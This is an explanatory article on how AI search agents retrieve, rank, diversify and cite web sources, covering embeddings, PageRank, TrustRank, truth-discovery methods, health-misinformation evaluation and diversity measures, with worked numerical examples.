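# How AI search agents choose their sources, and what that does to the truth of their answers

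## What does an AI search agent do when it chooses sources?

An AI search agent is a language model that writes its own search queries, reads the results and composes an answer, often over several rounds. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek all do this when they search the web. They build on an older technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to a question and the model answers from both those documents and its training. In the simplest version, the software searches once, following fixed steps. Microsoft still offers developers this version, in which the user's question goes straight to the search tool and the model answers from the top-ranked sources. It also offers an agentic version, in which the model manages the search itself.

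However an agent searches, its answer draws on very little of the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that four commercial assistants received on average between 14 and 43 results per user prompt and cited between 2% and 34% of them. Source selection is the set of choices an agent makes about which documents to retrieve, open, rely on and cite.

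*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi et al., 2025) reproduces conflicting search results for the question "Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes?" One passage reports that fasting led to weight loss and lower insulin needs in a few small human studies. Another advises people with diabetes against it. A third describes intermittent fasting as an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes. If an agent kept only one of these passages, its answer would depend on which one it kept.

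### From the question to a pool of candidates

The agent first decides whether to search at all. A model learns a lot about diabetes in training, so it may answer a question about it from memory, without using any web sources. A company that deploys a model can influence this decision through the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that users do not normally see. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for developers, Claude by default searches for things that change, such as news and prices, and answers directly on established facts, but a system prompt can make it more or less likely to search. Some products remove the choice, such as one of OpenAI's interfaces for developers, which searches before every reply.

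Amani and colleagues tested how much search instructions matter by swapping them among three OpenAI models. They used instructions that outsiders had reverse-engineered and published, and ran each model on the same 1,000 user prompts with its own instructions and with the others'. With its own instructions, o4-mini searched on 634 prompts, and with the stricter instructions of GPT-5.3-chat it searched on 478. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 with its own instructions and on 169 with those of o4-mini. The instructions affected how often the models searched, but the choice of model had a larger effect.

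Next the model turns the question into short queries, nearly always under 15 words in the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected. The agent may send several at once or one after another. Later queries borrow words from earlier results and add dates, places and names. The wording of a query excludes some material. For example, "intermittent fasting type 2 diabetes benefits" and "fasting diabetes low blood sugar risk" are both fair versions of the question, but they would probably bring back different pages. Instructions can also shape how the agent searches. The experimental agent in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) is instructed to prefer short keyword searches, to look through the current ranking before rewriting a query, and to stop as soon as it has enough evidence.

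A search provider then takes over from the model. It holds an index of pages, and a component called the retriever picks out those that seem to match the query. These pages form the candidate pool, and the model will read only a few of them. A page outside the pool cannot affect that round of the search, however good it is. Outsiders know least about this stage. Amani and colleagues could see the queries and the results, but not the ranking that produced the results.

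Developers have one visible way to control an agent's sources. OpenAI lets them limit a search to as many as 100 domains or block as many as 100. Its sample code for a question about a diabetes drug allows PubMed, the World Health Organization and three US government sites, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. An agent with those settings would not retrieve a patient forum on fasting.

Retrievers match queries to documents in two main ways. Keyword methods, of which BM25 is the standard one, score a document by the query words it contains and give rare words more weight. The other way uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that a neural network computes from a piece of text, so that texts on similar matters get similar lists. The system usually cuts each document into chunks in advance and stores an embedding for each chunk, as Wang, Wang and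 Nie (2025), in *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies*, explain. When a query *q* arrives, the system computes its embedding as well and compares it with that of each stored chunk *d*, commonly by cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The chunks with the highest scores enter the pool.

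Such a score depends on what a text is about and hardly at all on what it claims. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) gives the example of a town with 1,200 residents in 2010. That statement, a paraphrase, and a sentence giving the number as 1,400 all lie close together in the embedding space. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a large scale by using a language model to rewrite passages in real documents so that each document supported the opposite of its original claim but otherwise stayed the same. Two current embedding retrievers scored the original above the altered version 56% and 52% of the time, which is close to chance. BM25 did so 69% of the time, presumably because the originals shared more words with the query, since BM25 doesn't assess truth either. Some of the alterations were imperfect. In a sample of 120 pairs,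 one of two human checkers agreed only 58% of the time that the altered document had stopped supporting the original claim. But BM25 was tested on pairs from the same collection and still distinguished them better than the embedding retrievers did.

### From the pool to the citation

The retriever selects candidates only roughly, so many systems pass them to a reranker, which reorders them and drops those below a cut-off before the model reads the rest. The typical reranker is a cross-encoder, a model that takes in the query and a document together and scores how well the document answers the query. The retriever only compares their embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed separately for each. Cross-encoders are at least 200 times slower than comparing stored embeddings, by one measurement that Banerjee and Usbeck cite, so systems use them only on a shortlist. For the fasting question,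 a good reranker would place a passage on what fasting does to blood sugar in diabetics above a general diet page that mentions diabetes once.

In a commercial assistant, the provider usually controls this step and doesn't show it. The model can also do some of the filtering. With recent versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude writes and runs code that filters the results before they enter its context, the text it can take into account at one time. As a result, Claude never reads some of what the search returned.

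A search result is often just a title and a snippet. OpenAI lists searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as separate actions, and the model chooses which pages to open and search within. If it doesn't open a page, it has only the snippet to go on, which may mislead. Cattan and colleagues describe the query "When did Toyota first come?", for which Google's snippets gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles were about different things, such as separate divisions of the company and the release of its first cars. An agent that read only the snippets would have seen a factual dispute where there was none. How much page text the model receives depends partly on a budget that the developer sets.

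The agent can repeat these steps. In the loop that *Agentic-R* (2026) formalises, the model reasons about what information it still lacks, writes a query, receives passages, and repeats this until it judges that it has enough. Stopping is also a selection decision, because it excludes whatever the next query would have found.

The model then has to weigh each passage against the others and against its own memory. Instructions may guide this step, but the model makes the judgment. A careful reader of the three fasting passages would notice that one rests on a few small studies and that another concerns only type 2 diabetes, rather than just going with the most confident sentence.

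The agent adds citations last, and they are a poor record of what shaped the answer. OpenAI gives developers a list of every web address the model consulted and a usually shorter list of the pages it cites. Amani and colleagues found claims supported only by pages that the agent had retrieved but never cited.

A citation can also support less than it appears to. In an example from Anthropic, Claude searches for "claude shannon birth date", receives the Wikipedia article on the mathematician Claude Shannon, and answers that he was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The extract attached to the citation, which is limited to 150 characters, includes the date but not the town, so a reader who wants to check the town has to open the page.

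### Grounded and false

Discussions of source quality mix up several ideas. Relevance, authority and credibility are properties of documents. A relevant page is about the question, and retrievers and rerankers try to score relevance. Authority is the standing that a page or site appears to have, judging by signals such as links, popularity or reputation, but an authoritative page can be inaccurate. A credibility rating is a rating body's or evaluator's judgement of how reliable a source is. Groundedness and truthfulness are properties of answers. A statement is grounded if the documents it is based on support it. An answer is truthful if it is correct and represents the state of the evidence fairly.

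Embedding retrievers treat passages that discuss the same entities as a claim as if they confirmed it. The biomedical question-answering system in *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) therefore runs separate searches for passages that support a claim and passages that contradict it. Contradictions are rare, so the system collects 1,000 candidates when it looks for them and only 100 when it looks for support.

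A supported answer is also easy to mistake for a true one. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a BBC reporter named Germain recounts how he posted a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs on his own little-visited website. He cited a contest in South Dakota and put himself first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to anyone who asked. His page was highly relevant to the question but had almost no authority. A false answer that repeated the page faithfully would still get a full score for groundedness.

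An answer can match its source and still be false, even when nobody planted the source to mislead. Labenbacher and colleagues (2026) found that freely available AI tools confidently reproduced retracted scientific studies and could not reliably detect or flag them. A retracted paper may have appeared in a respected journal, and an answer can match its text exactly. An answer can also be true without a source, as when a model correctly names the town where Shannon was born from memory.

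*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, a 2025 evaluation of four chat assistants, scored how many of an assistant's claims had support in any source and how many had support in a credible one. The second score was lower for every assistant. A groundedness score that counts support from any source therefore makes an assistant that relies on poor pages look more reliable than it is.

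### Three kinds of question

Whether an answer is truthful also depends on the kind of question. Some questions have a known answer. The Titanic set sail on April 10, 1912, and an assistant should say so without hedging. If sources disagree on such a question, at least one of them is wrong or out of date. Cattan and colleagues found a page that dated the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break* to May 30, 2017, but the season began on April 4 and ended on May 30. They also found pages that put the number of countries recognising same-sex marriage at 35, 37 and 38, depending on when each page was written. An assistant should discard the error in the first case and prefer the newest figure in the second.

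On other questions, such as fasting with diabetes, the evidence is mixed. A truthful answer describes which way the evidence leans, how strongly, and for which patients. An assistant can fail by reporting one study as if it settled the question, or by presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one.

Some questions depend on values. More studies would not settle whether humans are fundamentally good or evil, for example. The most an assistant can do is set out the main positions in terms their holders would accept, without presenting one as a finding. Questions of value and questions with mixed evidence are both contested, meaning that informed people disagree about them, but for different reasons.

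Cattan and colleagues put conflicting research and conflicting opinions in one category, and ask the model to summarise the viewpoints neutrally in both cases. That seems right for their example about good and evil, but it is too weak a standard for their example about whether paracetamol works better than a placebo. When research mostly favours one side, a neutral summary misleads the reader about where the research points.

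Some disagreements between sources are only apparent. Whether public transport is faster than driving depends on the city, so sources that answer yes and no can both be right. For one collection of 458 queries, annotators had to judge whether one person could reasonably agree with every source at once. They placed 115 queries in this compatible group and another 115 among the real conflicts. The researchers had picked queries that were likely to produce disagreement, so these numbers are weak evidence of how common each type is in ordinary use.

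An agent also has to infer what type of question it has been asked. Cattan and colleagues also discuss the question "Is unlimited vacation time beneficial for employees?" Researchers can provide evidence by counting the days off that people actually take, but the answer also depends on what one thinks employers owe their employees. An agent that searches only for studies will miss that second part.

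## How do search engines rank pages by authority, and does authority track truth?

A search provider ranks its results before an agent reads any of them, and matching words alone ranks them poorly. In the late 1990s, Brin and Page described the first version of Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. They had seen a search for "Bill Clinton" on a major search engine return a page containing only a picture and a three-word insult. Their own system also used the links between pages, on the theory that a page that many others cite is usually worth reading.

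### PageRank

Brin and Page named their link score PageRank and explained it with a "random surfer", who starts on a random page and keeps clicking links. At each page, the surfer has a small chance of getting bored and jumping to another random page. A page's PageRank is the probability of finding the surfer there. It is high if many pages link to the page, or if a few high-scoring pages do.

Suppose the web has *N* pages, and pages *T*₁ to *T*ₙ link to page *A*. *C*(*T*) is the number of links going out of page *T*, and *d* is the probability that the surfer keeps clicking, usually 0.85. Then:

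PR(*A*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × [PR(*T*₁)/*C*(*T*₁) + … + PR(*T*ₙ)/*C*(*T*ₙ)]

The first term covers random jumps, and the second covers clicks. Each page splits its score equally among the pages it links to. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) gives the formula in this form. Brin and Page printed the first term as 1 − *d*, which makes the scores add up to *N*, although their text says they add up to one. They also described *d* as the chance that a surfer gets bored, but in the formula that chance is 1 − *d*.

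Every score depends on other scores, so a computer starts with equal values and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle. For example, a web might consist of four pages about the Titanic, which sailed on April 10, 1912. A popular fan site gives the wrong date. An archive gives the right one and links to the fan site to correct it.

| Page | Sailing date | Links to | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final |
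|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan site | April 14 (wrong) | Both blogs | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Archive | April 10 (right) | Fan site | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Blog 1 | None | Fan site | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Blog 2 | None | Fan site, archive | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

In round 1, the fan site receives 0.25 from blog 1, 0.125 from blog 2 and 0.25 from the archive. Multiplying the total by 0.85 and adding 0.0375 for random jumps gives it a score of 0.57. The fan site's final score is more than three times the archive's. The archive's correction contributes to this gap because the formula counts every link as an endorsement. If the archive linked to blog 2 instead, the fan site would score 0.32 and the archive 0.18.

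Google has always combined PageRank with other signals. Its first version also used how close together the query words were on a page, how large their font was, and what words other pages used when linking to it. None of these signals measures whether a fact on the page, such as a date, is correct.

### Hubs, authorities and trusted seeds

PageRank gives a page one score for all queries. In *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment*, Kleinberg wanted a separate score for each topic, because some pages are popular whatever the query. When he ranked pages connected with the query "java" by how many links they received, the top results included two good sites on the programming language, but also advertisements for Caribbean holidays and the home page of Amazon's bookshop.

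His method takes about 200 results from an ordinary search engine and adds pages that they link to or that link to them, usually making 1,000 to 5,000 pages in total. It ignores links within a site, which are mostly for navigation. Each page then gets two scores. Its authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to it, and its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the pages it links to. The computer rescales and recalculates both until they stabilise. A page with a high hub score is something like a well-chosen reading list on Java. The holiday advertisements get low authority scores because the pages that link to them don't also link to the main Java sites.

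People can cheat both methods, for example by creating many bogus pages that link to one target. Gyöngyi and colleagues tried to counter this with TrustRank, which differs from PageRank only in that a bored surfer always jumps to one of a small set of sites that a person has checked. Trust spreads from these seed sites along links and weakens with distance. The method relies on good pages seldom linking to bad ones.

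The researchers tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. One of them examined 1,250 candidate seed sites and kept 178, all controlled by an identifiable body such as a government agency, university or company. They then sorted all the sites into 20 groups by score and inspected a sample from each. Almost 20% of the usable sample in the second-highest PageRank group was spam, while the top five TrustRank groups contained virtually none.

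This is good evidence that TrustRank finds spam, but little evidence that it finds accurate sites, because a site counted as bad only if it tried to deceive search engines. Even sites that existed only to get clicks from banner ads counted as good. More than a third of all the sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank could not tell which of them were good.

Trusted seeds would not put the Titanic archive ahead of the fan site either. Even with the archive as the only seed, the fan site outscores it by 0.42 to 0.23, because the archive links to the fan site to correct it, and that link passes on trust. If the archive linked to blog 2 instead, it would outscore the fan site by 0.30 to 0.24.

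Google says PageRank is still one of its core ranking systems, though it has changed a lot since the 1990s. Under Google's published guidelines, the people it pays to rate search results assess experience, expertise, authoritativeness and, most importantly, trustworthiness. Google uses these ratings to evaluate its ranking systems, but they don't directly change a page's rank. The guidelines therefore show what Google wants its rankings to reward, but not how well its automatic signals detect it.

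### Estimating accuracy from the claims themselves

Kleinberg suspected that nothing on a page could properly establish its authority. Harvard's home page, for instance, is not the page that uses the word "Harvard" most. Accuracy is different from authority, and researchers in the field of truth discovery try to estimate it from what sources claim. The simplest method is to accept whatever most sources say. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) compares this with eleven more elaborate methods, including TruthFinder (Yin et al., 2008).

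TruthFinder starts by giving every source the same reliability, *t*. It then calculates its confidence in each claim as one minus the probability that all the sources making it are wrong:

confidence = 1 − (1 − *t*₁)(1 − *t*₂)…(1 − *t*ₖ)

If two sources with a reliability of 0.8 make the same claim, its confidence is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.96. The method then sets each source's reliability to the average confidence of its claims and repeats the calculation. A source that often agrees with well-supported claims gains influence on questions where the sources are more evenly split. The full method also lets similar claims support each other and reduces the resulting confidence, which otherwise tends to be too high.

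Multiplying the probabilities makes sense only if sources make mistakes independently, but sources on the web often copy one another. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) mentions the premature obituary of Steve Jobs, a false story that spread across many sources.

*Integrating Conflicting Data*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, describes a way to detect copying between sources without knowing which published first. Two sources that share a mistake probably didn't make it independently, because there are many ways to be wrong. Agreement on true values is weaker evidence of copying, since a question usually has only one right answer and accurate sources will often agree on it without copying.

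By their equations, a shared error is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared true value. Suppose that each source is wrong 20% of the time, that there are 100 possible wrong values, and that a copier copies 80% of its data. Two independent sources both give the true value for an item with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and the same wrong value with probability 0.2²/100 = 0.0004. If one copies from the other, the probabilities are about 0.77 and 0.16. A shared true value is therefore only 1.2 times as likely under copying, while a shared error is 400 times as likely. Each item on which the two sources differ cuts the odds of copying to a fifth of what they were.

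The algorithm uses wrong values to detect copying, but it can't identify those values until it has discounted the copies. It therefore alternates between the two steps, as TruthFinder does with reliability and confidence.

Dong and her co-authors tried this on 877 online bookshops, whose author lists for 1,263 computer science books were often wrong. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. The most common author list was right for 71% of them. Weighting the shops by estimated accuracy raised this to 79%, discounting copies instead raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. A version that also let similar author lists support each other reached 89%. TruthFinder got 83%, but without its allowance for similar lists it got 71%, the same as simple voting. That reduced version also estimated the shops' average accuracy at 0.91, when the sampled figure was 0.54.

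The bookshops also provide a test of authority. The researchers identified the ten shops that others seemed to copy most, which were also unusually large. A vote among those ten alone gave the right answer for only 58% of the books. Being copied by other shops was therefore a poor guide to a shop's accuracy, for the same reason that being linked to can be a poor guide to a page's.

Estimating sources' accuracy also has weaknesses. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, 5 of them independent, four coordinated sources were enough to get one false value accepted if they were otherwise accurate and didn't look too much like copies of each other. A source can therefore gain trust by being right about easy facts, then use that trust to get a false claim accepted. Getting five false values accepted this way took more than 700 sources.

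It is also hard to say which truth discovery method is best. *From Appearance to Essence* used synthetic data to show that checking methods against only a few known answers biases the comparison. Comparisons on the bookshop data may have this problem, because the 100 book covers are only a small part of it. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues concluded that no single method suits every case and built a tool that combines several.

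### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

Dong later worked at Google, where she and others applied the same idea to the web. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) defines a source's trustworthiness as the probability that a fact it gives is correct. A site does not lose points for giving few facts, as long as they are right.

The system starts with 16 extraction programs that turn text into triples, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). The programs make far more mistakes than the pages do, so the system has to estimate whether a page contains a triple before it attributes an error to the page. In one example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it, but the programs produce twelve extractions for each country. The system compares the programs to learn which are reliable, and recovers the four-to-two split.

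It then weighs each page by its accuracy. If a page has accuracy *A* and there are *n* possible wrong values, the page multiplies the odds of the value it gives by *nA*/(1 − *A*). With an accuracy of 0.6 and ten wrong values, that factor is 15. Four pages that say "USA" multiply its odds by 15⁴, or 50,625, while two pages that agree on another value multiply that value's odds by 15², or 225, so "USA" ends up with a probability of 99.5%. The method then resets each page's accuracy to the average probability of its facts, weighted by how likely the page is to contain them, and repeats the process.

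The system was much better at ranking true triples above false ones when it started from Freebase, a curated database of facts, instead of assuming that all sources were equally accurate. Its score on a standard measure of this ranking rose from 0.44 to 0.69. Freebase also supplied many of the answers used in scoring, so this result probably somewhat overstates the improvement.

In a random sample of 2,000 websites, trust scores and PageRank were almost unrelated. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of all sites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. The researchers checked 100 sites with trust scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 to be trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

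These results are strong evidence against treating popularity as accuracy, at least for simple facts such as someone's nationality. They are weaker evidence about subjects such as medicine, because a triple can't easily express that a treatment helps some patients a little. The gossip sites are also an extreme case, and they came from a ready-made list. Trust scores can also mislead. Twelve of the 100 sites had too few informative facts, including a Hindi film site that earned credit for repeatedly stating that its films are in Hindi. The system also didn't check for copying, because nobody had yet made copy detection work for billions of sources.

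### Ranking correct health pages above harmful ones

Health searches are a harder test, because a relevant page can recommend a useless or dangerous treatment. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), research groups test their search systems on the same queries. TREC held a health misinformation track from 2019 to 2022, out of concern that searchers may not recognise false claims about treatments. One topic in 2022 was whether WD-40, a spray lubricant, helps with arthritis (the expected answer was no).

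*Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, describes a search test that counts incorrect pages as harmful, whereas most tests treat bad results as merely useless. Each ranking received one score for how closely it matched an ideal ordering of helpful pages and another for how closely it matched an ordering of harmful ones, according to the *Proceedings* published by NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC. A good system scores high on the first and low on the second.

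A system can be decent at finding relevant pages and still fail this test. In NIST's *Results* for 2021, an entry called watrrfall scored 0.054 for helpful pages and 0.096 for harmful ones. Its top ten results contained an average of 1.4 useful and correct pages and 1.8 incorrect pages. It also did better at ranking useful pages that assessors found credible (0.32) than useful pages that were correct (0.27). The two figures use different sets of pages, so the gap is only weak evidence that credible pages were easier to find than correct ones.

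Avoiding harmful pages is also not enough if a search misses the helpful ones. One entry in NIST's *Results* for 2020, CiTIUSCrdAdh, scored 0.059 for helpful pages and 0.008 for harmful ones. But it scored only 0.06 for ranking useful pages of any kind, so its low harmful score seems to come partly from finding little advice, good or bad. These are single entries from different years and can't establish how well the participating systems did overall, but they show why a health search needs to be scored on both helpful and harmful pages.

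### When authority is a good enough proxy

The main argument for ranking by authority is that it takes little computation and works on any subject. Brin and Page could calculate PageRank for 26 million pages in a few hours on a medium-sized workstation, without interpreting any text. Knowledge-Based Trust needed 16 extraction programs, and found at least five usable facts on only about 119 million of more than two billion pages. Links also contain human judgments that a page's owner cannot simply write into the page. Since relevance scores hardly depend on whether a claim is true, even a weak signal of quality could improve on them.

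Authority works best when the institution behind a page is the source of the fact. Harvard's own site is the right place to find its application deadline, and search engines can use links to identify that site well. Authority also helps against spam, as TrustRank demonstrated. For a medical question that can't be settled with a database of triples, a page from a major health agency is a sensible starting point, especially for an agent that can read only a few pages.

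Authority fails as a proxy for accuracy when people link for other reasons, as they do with gossip, or when a prominent source makes a mistake that others repeat. It also undervalues small specialist sites and new pages, which may be correct but have few links. Ranking by authority can only reorder the pages that exist. Germain's page about hot-dog-eating journalists had almost no authority, but search engines had no better page on the subject to rank above it.

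## How do search engines diversify results, and what do diversity measures reward?

Relevance and authority scores rate each page separately. The survey *Search Result Diversification* (Santos, Macdonald and Ounis, 2015) explains that ranking by such scores gives users the best list only if the search engine can accurately estimate how likely each page is to be relevant, and if a page's relevance doesn't depend on what else the user has read. The first condition fails when a query is ambiguous, and the second fails when results repeat the same information.

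Someone who searches for "bond" might want the debt security, a string quartet or James Bond. According to studies of search logs and users cited in the survey, about 16% of queries are ambiguous. Many other queries have a clear subject but don't specify what the user wants to know about it. A search for "james bond", for example, could be for books, films or games.

Redundancy is also common. Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (2008), in *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, cite a finding that more than 17% of the documents in a large collection of government web pages were essentially duplicates of others. Redundancy is probably a bigger problem than ambiguity for an AI search agent. The agent can clarify a query by adding words, but it reads only a few dozen results, and every duplicate takes the place of a page that might have added information.

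Diversification means choosing documents that differ from one another, and not only the ones most relevant to the query.

### Maximal marginal relevance

The standard method is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998) introduced in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. It builds a list one document at a time. At each step, it scores every remaining document *d* by its relevance, minus a penalty for its similarity to the closest document *s* already on the list:

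MMR(*d*) = *λ* × relevance(*d*) − (1 − *λ*) × max similarity(*d*, *s*)

The weight *λ* lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the method ranks by relevance alone, and at 0 it only avoids similarity.

Suppose a search on fasting and diabetes returns four documents. A and B report the same trial, C is a clinic's warning about low blood sugar, and D is a general article on dieting. A has the highest relevance, 0.90, so it goes first. The others then score as follows:

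| Document | Relevance | Similarity to A | Score at *λ* = 0.5 | Score at *λ* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.88 | 0.95 | −0.035 | 0.331 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.440 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.390 |

With any weight below 0.6, MMR picks D, the least relevant document, which differs from A mainly because it is hardly about diabetes. With a weight of 0.7, it picks C, and with any weight above about 0.87, it picks B, the near-copy. The right weight depends on the candidates, but a developer has to choose it before seeing them.

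Carbonell and Goldstein suggested starting a search with a weight of about 0.3 to get an overview of a subject, then reformulating the query and using about 0.7 to focus on the most important parts. They ran a pilot with five undergraduates, four of whom chose MMR over ordinary ranking for a search task. The pilot recorded the students' preferences but didn't test whether MMR helped them find more accurate information.

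*Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) reports that LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used frameworks for building RAG systems, both let developers turn on MMR with a single setting, but neither includes guidance on when to use it.

### Covering what the user might mean

MMR is based on the assumption that documents that differ from each other will meet different user needs, but it doesn't model those needs. Intent-aware methods start from a list of possible needs and try to cover them.

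*Diversifying Search Results* (Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2009) uses the example of the query "Flash", which could mean Adobe's Flash player, the hero Flash Gordon or a village in Britain. If 60% of users want the software, a proportional list of ten would include six pages about it, but after the official Adobe site, the other five would add little. The paper's algorithm, IA-Select, is therefore designed to maximise the chance that an average user finds at least one useful page.

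The algorithm initially weights each meaning by the share of users who intend it. A page's score for a meaning is the meaning's current weight times the probability that the page would satisfy a user who intends it. The algorithm adds up each page's scores, picks the page with the highest total, and then reduces the weight of each meaning that page covers. If the page would satisfy half the users who intend a meaning, that meaning's weight falls by half.

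In the paper's worked example, 70% of users intend one meaning and 30% another. The best page for the common meaning satisfies half of the users who intend it, so it scores 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and goes first. The common meaning's weight then falls to 0.35, because half of those users are already satisfied. Its next-best page satisfies only 20% of the users who intend it, so it now scores 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07. Three pages on the rarer meaning each satisfy 33% of the users who intend it and score 0.3 × 0.33, or about 0.10, so one of them goes second. Three of the final five results cover the rarer meaning, because no single page serves it well and the common meaning has few other good pages.

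IA-Select needs a fixed classification of topics. xQuAD, which Santos, Macdonald and Ounis (2010) presented in *Exploiting Query Reformulations for Web Search Result Diversification*, uses sub-queries instead, such as the reformulations that search engines suggest to their users. For "java", these might include "java development kit" and "java indonesia tourism". The score of a document *d* for a query *q* is:

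(1 − *λ*) P(*d*|*q*) + *λ* Σᵢ [P(*q*ᵢ|*q*) × P(*d*|*q*ᵢ) × Πⱼ (1 − P(*d*ⱼ|*q*ᵢ))]

The first part is ordinary relevance. For each sub-query *q*ᵢ, the second part multiplies three numbers: how important the sub-query is, how well the document answers it, and the probability that none of the documents *d*ⱼ already on the list has answered it. If an earlier page has a 90% chance of satisfying someone who wants the development kit, another page about the kit keeps only a tenth of its diversity score for that sub-query. A higher *λ* means more diversity in this formula but less in MMR.

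An agent that splits a question into several searches does something similar, but without a formula to balance the results. Both depend on a complete list of needs. If none of the sub-queries about fasting mentions low blood sugar, a page on that risk may get no credit for covering it.

### Scoring a whole set

A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability model that gives a low probability to sets whose members are alike. Kulesza (2012) argues in *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* that this makes DPPs a natural way to choose a relevant but varied subset, and applies them to picking sentences for a summary.

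To use a DPP on search results, the system builds a table with one row and one column for each document. In the version that Brouillette and colleagues use, each entry is the relevance of the row's document, times the relevance of the column's document, times the similarity between the two. The system then takes the part of the table that belongs to a possible selection and computes its determinant, a single number that measures the volume the documents span. For two documents, the determinant comes to:

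relevance₁² × relevance₂² × (1 − similarity²)

For the fasting documents, this gives about 0.06 for A with B, 0.44 for A with C, and 0.29 for A with D. The DPP therefore ranks C as the best companion to A without needing a preset weight. Two identical documents would score zero, however relevant they were.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, as *Faster Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes* (2017) notes, so no known efficient method always finds it. Choosing five documents from 100 allows more than 75 million combinations. Systems therefore add documents one at a time, each time taking the one that raises the determinant most. *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity* (2017) made this method much faster, which helped recommendation services use it.

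IA-Select takes the same kind of shortcut by picking pages one at a time, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible value for its objective.

### Measuring coverage and spread

Researchers score the resulting lists in two ways. Coverage measures compare a list with what the user needs, and spread measures only compare the documents with each other.

Subtopic recall, the simplest coverage measure, is the share of a query's subtopics that at least one document on the list covers. If the fasting question has four subtopics (weight loss, insulin needs, low blood sugar and medication) and the list covers two of them, the list's subtopic recall is 50%.

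Subtopic recall ignores the order of the list and gives no credit for repetition. Clarke, Kolla and colleagues proposed a finer measure, α-nDCG, which breaks the user's need into "nuggets", usually single facts. A document scores one point for each nugget that no earlier document contained, and (1 − *α*)ʳ points for each nugget that *r* earlier documents contained. With *α* at 0.5, the second mention scores half a point and the third a quarter. The measure divides each document's points by log₂(1 + rank), so documents near the top count more, and then divides the total by the total for an ideal ordering.

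Their example is a search for "Norwegian Cruise Lines (NCL)", with six questions about the company as the nuggets. In an ordinary keyword search, the first article answered two of the questions, and the next two each repeated one of those answers, the name of a firm that had tried to take over the company. These articles earned 2, 0.5 and 0.25 points, while the best three available would have earned 2, 2 and 1. After the discount for rank, the list scored 0.65 of the best possible total. A measure that only counted relevant articles would have given both lists a perfect score.

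Agreement between independent sources is evidence that a claim is true, and TruthFinder uses it that way. Diversity measures that penalise repetition discount this evidence. With *α* at 0.5, α-nDCG gives a second independent source half credit, the same as it would give a copy of the first. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that repetition may be useful because it can increase a user's confidence that information is correct.

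The Vendi score is a measure of spread. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where a similar formula gives the effective number of species in a population. For *n* documents, it starts from a table of the similarities between every pair, divides each entry by *n*, and computes the table's eigenvalues *μ*₁ to *μ*ₙ. These are numbers that add up to 1 and are more even when the documents have less in common. The score is then:

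Vendi = exp(−Σ *μ*ᵢ ln *μ*ᵢ)

For *n* documents, the Vendi Score runs from 1, when they are all identical, to *n*, when they have nothing in common. For a pair with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. In the fasting example, A and B therefore count as 1.12 documents, A and C as 1.84, and A and D as 1.99. The general dieting article gives the highest score because the measure ignores relevance. Friedman and Dieng say it should be used alongside a measure of quality.

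The passages in a list can therefore become more different from one another while covering fewer subtopics. Brouillette and colleagues measured both effects on HotpotQA, whose questions each require passages from two different Wikipedia articles. They treated the two articles as subtopics and selected five passages from about 100 candidates. Choosing the passages most similar to the question gave a Vendi score of 3.08 and a subtopic recall of 78.7%. MMR with a weight of 0.3 raised the Vendi score to 4.00 but lowered subtopic recall to 48.1%. The candidates included few near-duplicates, which puts MMR at a disadvantage, and 0.3 was the lowest weight tested. At a weight of 0.9, subtopic recall was 78.0%.

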